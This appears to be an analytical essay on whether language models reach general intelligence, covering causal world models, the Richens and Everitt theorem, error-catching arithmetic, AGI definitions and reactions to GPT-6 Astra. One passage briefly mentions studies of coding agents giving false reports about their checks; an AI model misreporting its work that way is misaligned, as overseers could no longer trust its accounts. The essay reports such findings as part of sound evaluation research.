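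Some critics object that language models lack a world model, an internal representation of how the world works. Chen's group replies that having one "requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances differed". This makes the objection testable, and the results are mixed. Gemini 3 Pro did worse than people on counterfactual questions about short passages, but GPT-5 did better than adults at finding a machine's hidden rule by experiment. The standard is also easy to apply too loosely. CausaLab's agents often predicted a crystal's frequency correctly but got its causes wrong, so tests must include circumstances that break the usual correlations.

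Researchers have also looked for world models inside networks. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) describes a network that was trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello and developed an internal representation of the board. When researchers altered that representation, the predicted moves changed to match, even for board states outside the training data. But Othello is a small world with fixed rules, and a commenter on Leiter Reports (2026) cites studies both for and against the idea that such networks have systematic world models.

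Chen's group replies that hallucination is becoming rarer and would not disqualify a system from general intelligence anyway, because people also have false memories and biases and often assert them confidently. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a generally intelligent system never errs, but it does not address the complaint that these systems fail to notice their errors. One commenter on Daily Nous says that a philosophy professor can usually tell where their knowledge runs out, and expects the professor's actual mistakes to match, whereas a language model's mistakes are completely unpredictable. "Completely" is too strong, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 withdrew wrong answers much more often than right ones. But several other models kept nearly all their answers, right or wrong, and comparing error rates would not reveal that difference.

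### The same answers from different processes

Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published a short response in Nature and a longer version online. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they argue that the Comment confuses success on benchmarks with the flexibility that "AGI" originally meant. They add that very different processes can produce identical behaviour. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them and could do the same with new ones, but nobody concludes that pigeons reason flexibly about people.

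They name causality and error monitoring among the areas where machines and people differ. Their most concrete evidence is a 2025 study of judgements about news sources, in which language models often reached the same verdicts as people. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models tended to give confident verdicts even when the input pointed out the uncertainty. This supports the complaint about confidence, at least for models of that time, but it is weak evidence about whether a model can find a mistake once it checks its work.

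Other parts of the reply are weaker. The essay says current systems depend extensively on people for correction, yet GPT-5.5 eventually repaired more than half of its faulty solutions to command-line tasks without help. The essay also cites an economist's estimate that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. That figure also depends on prices, regulation and the habits of firms, so it is poor evidence about what a system can do.

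In a discussion on Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin uses an extreme case to argue that intelligence depends on how a system produces its answers. A large enough look-up table could in principle give suitable answers to anything typed on a keyboard, he says, yet nobody would call it intelligent. He accepts that the table might be larger than the visible universe but considers its size irrelevant to the concept of intelligence. Size matters more when judging an actual system, because no real model can store an answer to every possible question. When a model succeeds on new questions, the plausible explanations are shortcuts, general methods or a mixture of the two, and well-designed tests can distinguish between them.

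Vannacci, in *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, objects that human minds and language models are not directly comparable, so judging both by their output treats them as more alike than they are. Engineers designed the models and know how they trained them, but that knowledge does not reveal what the models learned. Bergen concedes, in remarks that Johnson quotes, that "we do not understand why we were successful" in building these systems. That ignorance weakens confident claims either that the models reason or that they only imitate reasoning.

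Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, calls it circular to build a system using the same tests that are later used to evaluate it. This is a fair objection to the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person through conversation, because developers train models to write like people. The objection is weaker when the test is a private set of unfamiliar games.

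### Why one success predicts less in a machine

Chen's group is right that we need little evidence to call a person intelligent. We can rely on so little because, in people, one skill often predicts similar skills. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argues in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* that this isn't true of AI, which is excellent on some problems and surprisingly poor on similar ones. If, to use invented numbers, 90% of the people who pass a law exam can spot a flawed contract but only 60% of the models that pass can, then passing is weaker evidence of that skill in a model than in a person.

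In an example Mitchell gives, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and double Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, whatever their size. A solver who has learned that every number in such a problem matters may subtract the five and answer 185. Researchers at Apple reported in 2025 that every model they tested did substantially worse on problems with irrelevant details like this one. Newer models may well do better, but adding such details remains a useful test because they should not affect the answer.

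She also writes that current systems lack a sense of when to be confident, and that whatever world models they have are not like ours. The first claim fits some models better than others. The second could be true without counting against general intelligence, since a system might represent causes in an unfamiliar way and still correctly predict what an action will do. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) describes her remedy, which is to borrow methods from psychologists who study babies and animals. These psychologists have to rule out simple explanations because their subjects can't describe their reasoning. Language models can describe their reasoning, but the description may not match what produced the answer.

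### Why a general system might need causal reasoning

In the earlier hospital example, doctors treated mostly severe cases, and 58% of treated patients recovered. The hospital now plans to treat all of the next 1,000 patients, and a manager has to reserve beds for those who will not recover. Two forecasters did equally well under the old policy. One relies on the old association and predicts that 420 patients will not recover. The other knows that severity influenced both treatment and recovery and predicts 300, which is right if severity is the only confounder.

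A general system has to cope with many such changes, and often can't gather new data first. Richens and Everitt proved that if an agent copes well enough with enough of them, its behaviour must contain a causal model. Their measure is regret, the amount by which an agent's expected score falls short of the best possible. The proof assumes that:

- the agent's decision does not alter the parts of the environment that affect its score, as reserving beds does not alter who recovers;
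- the best decision depends on the environment's probabilities, so no single choice is always right;
- the agent keeps its regret low after every "local" change to the environment, meaning one that sets or shifts a variable without regard to the others, and after every random mixture of such changes.

The agent can be told which change has occurred, but it isn't retrained. Under these conditions, except in a few finely balanced environments, an observer can use the agent's decisions alone to reconstruct the causal graph and probabilities of everything that affects the score. The reconstruction is exact when regret is zero, and for small regret the error grows in proportion to the regret.

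A simplified case shows how decisions can reveal probabilities. Suppose an agent scores a point whenever it carries an umbrella on a wet day or leaves it at home on a dry one. It should carry the umbrella if the chance of rain exceeds one half. An observer who doesn't know the natural chance of rain, p, tells the agent that a machine will force rain on a share q of days, chosen at random. If the agent starts carrying the umbrella when q passes 2/7, then

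$$\frac{2}{7} + \frac{5}{7}\,p = \frac{1}{2}, \qquad \text{so } p = 0.3$$

Changing other variables reveals the arrows in the causal graph. For example, if forcing clouds into the sky moves the switching point, clouds affect rain. The barometer has no effect on rain if tampering with it leaves the switching point unchanged, even though barometer readings and rain usually go together.

Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that a good enough causal model is sufficient to find low-regret decisions after such changes. They conclude that causal models are a necessary ingredient of robust and general AI. Extending the result from "robust" to "general" needs care because the proof uses a very demanding standard of robustness. Few people would keep their regret low after every possible change to a complicated environment, yet we still call people generally intelligent. The result makes it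 plausible that more adaptable systems need more causal knowledge, but it doesn't establish how much a system would need to match a person.

### What the theorem leaves open about language models

The theorem assumes an agent that adapts well. It does not show that any language model does, or that ordinary training will produce such an agent. Nobody has tested a language model against every local change in a realistic environment. Richens and Everitt note that training across many environments gives an agent an incentive to learn a causal model, but that it cannot learn one if the data do not determine it. They also say it is still disputed whether models that pass causal benchmarks genuinely reason.

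"Learned a causal model" also has a weaker meaning here than the phrase suggests. It requires only that the agent's decisions carry the same information as the model, in whatever form. A gigantic table listing the right decision for every change would qualify, so the theorem cannot settle Maudlin's objection. An agent could also qualify without being able to draw its causal graph or answer a causal question in words. The reconstructed model can answer questions about association and intervention, but it may not be enough to determine whether a particular patient would have recovered without treatment.

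The first assumption excludes most of what AI agents do, since an agent that edits files or runs experiments changes its environment. Richens and Everitt expect that the proof could be extended to such tasks. A follow-up, *General agents contain world models* (2025), reaches a similar conclusion for agents that pursue goals over several steps. But it also shows that an agent concerned only with the immediate outcome can act optimally without learning how its actions change the environment. How much causal knowledge a system needs therefore depends on its task.

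### Why a general system might need to notice its errors

The argument about errors rests on how quickly small risks add up. Suppose a task has n steps, each step goes wrong with probability e, and the system catches and repairs a share r of its errors before they do damage. If the steps are independent and a single unrepaired error ruins the task, then

$$P(\text{success}) = \bigl(1 - e(1-r)\bigr)^n$$

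With 98% accuracy per step, the results are:

| Errors caught and repaired | Success over 20 steps | Success over 100 steps | Steps before success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 13% | 34 |
| 30% | 75% | 24% | 49 |
| 81% | 93% | 68% | 182 |

Coding agents achieved roughly 30% on their first complete solutions. A system that detected 90% of its errors and repaired 90% of those would correct 81% overall.

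Checking can also introduce errors. If the system spoils 1% of its correct steps while checking them, success over 20 steps falls from 93% to 76% in the last row. In the middle row it falls from 75% to 62%, which is worse than not checking.

Real errors are rarely independent. An agent that misreads its instructions may get every later step wrong, and it will check each step against the same misreading. In the extreme case, if all the errors fell in 2% of tasks, the system would complete the other 98% even if it never checked its work. The figures show why catching errors matters on long tasks, but they cannot be used to predict how often a given agent will succeed.

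They also don't prove that self-error detection is indispensable. A system that got 99.62% of its steps right without checking any of them would match the bottom row. But it would need that accuracy on every kind of task, including unfamiliar ones, where mistakes are more likely. Designers of a narrow product can add a check for each fault they know about, but a general system will encounter faults that nobody foresaw and must catch them itself or rely on someone who can. People also rely on editors, auditors and colleagues, so some outside help is compatible with general intelligence.

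Tworek's complaint goes further, to whether failure changes what a model believes and knows. According to The Decoder, he would not call a system AGI unless it can work through difficulties and get unstuck, and he left OpenAI to work on the problem. An agent that sees a compiler reject its proof and then fixes the faulty step has corrected itself within one task. But its network hasn't changed, so it may make the same mistake in the next task unless its harness records the mistake. Self-correction therefore only partly answers Tworek's complaint, since a person who fixed every mistake but never learned from any would be seriously impaired.

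### What published definitions require

Definitions of general intelligence treat the two abilities unevenly. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, traces the term's history. It cites a 2007 book, *Artificial General Intelligence*, edited by Goertzel and Pennachin, whose definition included "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control", along with the ability to learn to solve new problems. The demand that a system monitor itself therefore predates language models' success at other tasks.

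*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as a system that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It adapts human intelligence tests to ten equally weighted domains, and GPT-5 scored 57% overall. The paper's list of abilities has no separate entry for causal reasoning or for noticing one's own errors. The closest entries to causal reasoning are induction, where GPT-5 scored two out of four points, and adaptation, the ability to infer an unstated rule from feedback, where it scored zero out of one. The closest entry to noticing one's own errors is avoiding hallucination, where it scored zero out of four. One sample question asks for Napoleon's strategy in his South African campaign, which never took place. This tests whether a model rejects a false premise in someone else's question, not whether it finds faults in its own work.

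A system could therefore reach 96% while failing the hallucination item completely. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a total can hide a crippling weakness and recommend publishing the whole profile of scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) instead combines the scores differently, so that high scores compensate less for a very low one. If a system scores 100 in nine domains and 10 in the tenth, the ordinary average is 91, the geometric mean is 79, and the harmonic mean, which penalises low scores more heavily, is 53. The right choice among these depends on how much a weakness in one ability impairs the use of the others, so calculation alone cannot determine it.

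Burnell and colleagues list metacognition and reasoning among ten faculties, but don't list causal reasoning as a separate one. They would compare each system with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, using the same tasks and tools. They say a system that scores below the median in any faculty has a significant weakness and will probably struggle in some real situations. But they report large gaps in the available tests of metacognition, and Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, announced a contest to build the missing tests. Until good tests with human scores exist, nobody can say whether a current system meets the standard for metacognition.

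OpenAI's charter defines AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*).

| Definition | Causal reasoning | Noticing one's own errors |
|---|---|---|
| Goertzel and Pennachin's book | Not named | Partly covered by self-understanding and self-control |
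| Hendrycks and colleagues | No separate entry | No separate entry; avoiding hallucination counts for 4% |
| Burnell and colleagues | Not one of the ten faculties | Part of metacognition, one of the ten |
| Chen's group | Needed for a world model, as the ability to answer counterfactual questions | Errors do not disqualify a system |
| OpenAI's charter | Matters if valuable work requires it | Matters if valuable work requires it |

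*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) concludes that the systems Hendrycks and colleagues examined do not equal a well-educated adult, because that standard requires them to match the adult across the whole profile of abilities. The same systems might pass a looser test of breadth and depth. Two people can therefore accept every result in the previous sections and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived.

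### How each side explains away results

A common defense of claims of general intelligence, that people fail these tests too, works only where people have taken the same test. It holds for GPT-5 on the hidden-rule experiments, where adults did worse, but not for Gemini 3 Pro on counterfactual questions about passages, where people did much better. It is mostly untested for self-error detection, because the studies of coding agents' checks and false reports did not give people the same tasks.

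A second defence is that a model may have an ability it failed to show in a test. The evidence for this is sometimes strong. Models that ignored an error corrected it after the word "Wait", and models that gave managers careless causal advice identified its weaknesses when asked for a causal perspective. Burnell and colleagues similarly distinguish a system's capabilities from its propensities, the things it tends to do. But the defence can't be tested unless some condition would bring out the ability without giving away the answer. Even then, the definition of general intelligence has to allow for prompting, and a person who checked their work only when told to would be a poor employee. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes that the well-educated-adult standard does not state whether prompted performance is enough.

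Critics similarly argue that a success is due to the harness rather than the model. Hendrycks and colleagues describe workarounds such as search tools and very long inputs as "capability contortions" that hide weaknesses in memory. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, because companies increasingly sell models and tools as one product. They admit, though, that this resembles calling a person more intelligent for owning a calculator. The fair approach is to decide beforehand whether the claim is about a model or a system, and to ask what the added software contributes. GPT-6 Astra got its higher score on ARC-AGI-3 with software that gave it memory of its own reasoning, and Business Standard observes that people also remember what they have just tried.

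Critics also suspect that developers train models on the kind of problem a test contains. People prepare for exams too, so preparation alone proves little. How far the learning carries over to other problems matters more. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rewording the questions or using similar but distinct ones, and Burnell and colleagues ask for private questions and independent checks. These precautions matter for a test like CLadder, where a simple program could learn many of the answers from surface patterns. If a high score holds up under new wording, new subjects and a different question generator, the critics' objection is much weaker.

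The charge that critics invent a new test after every success is also partly fair. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves call AGI a "constantly moving goalpost". A new test is legitimate if it fixes a demonstrable fault in the old one, such as a shortcut, but it is an evasion if the only objection to the old test is that a machine passed it. Advocates can change their criteria too. Daniel Story, commenting on Daily Nous, notes that Chen's group first defines AGI by the tasks people can do and later excludes physical tasks as an anthropocentric demand. Both sides could avoid the charge by publishing their criteria before the next model appears.

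### What the two sides have said since GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the launch on 3 September 2026 that people may look back and conclude that AGI arrived around this time, perhaps with this model, Live Science reports. OpenAI did not formally make the claim in its launch materials. On 6 September, Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which supplied the chips that trained the model, declared that AGI had arrived. He gave no definition or further evidence, according to Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026).

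The results don't settle whether GPT-6 Astra meets the standard for general intelligence in OpenAI's charter, which is outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. Business Standard reports that the model scored 72.6% on a test of operating a computer, 59.3% on realistic office tasks and 41.4% on automating multi-step workflows. Without human scores on the same tasks, these figures cannot show whether it outperforms people at any of this work.

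In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, written on the day of the launch, Marcus (2026) called the model impressive and accepted that it builds and uses symbolic world models, explicit notes on objects and rules, in some of its best work. He regards this as a vindication because he had campaigned for such models for nearly a decade. He now thinks the key question is how robust the ability is, and he expects many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

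This is a real concession, since it is hard to accept that a system builds models of unfamiliar games and still maintain that it only recites. Marcus has not obviously changed his demands, because he had already asked for robustness under novelty in an earlier essay with Quattrociocchi and Capraro. After Huang's announcement, he also measured the model against ten criteria he had drawn up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* (2026) reports his estimate that it might meet one or two. The list is a proposal, not an accepted standard, but it lets outsiders check whether his demands stay the same.

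His prediction about open-ended tasks is also testable. GPT-6 Astra's results on ACED give it some support, since the model repaired only about half of the simulated failing systems. But those simulations are not open-ended real-world tasks either. A better test would give the model and suitably trained people the same unfamiliar problems in working laboratories or businesses, with the same tools and time, and record which causes they identified and which of their own errors they caught.
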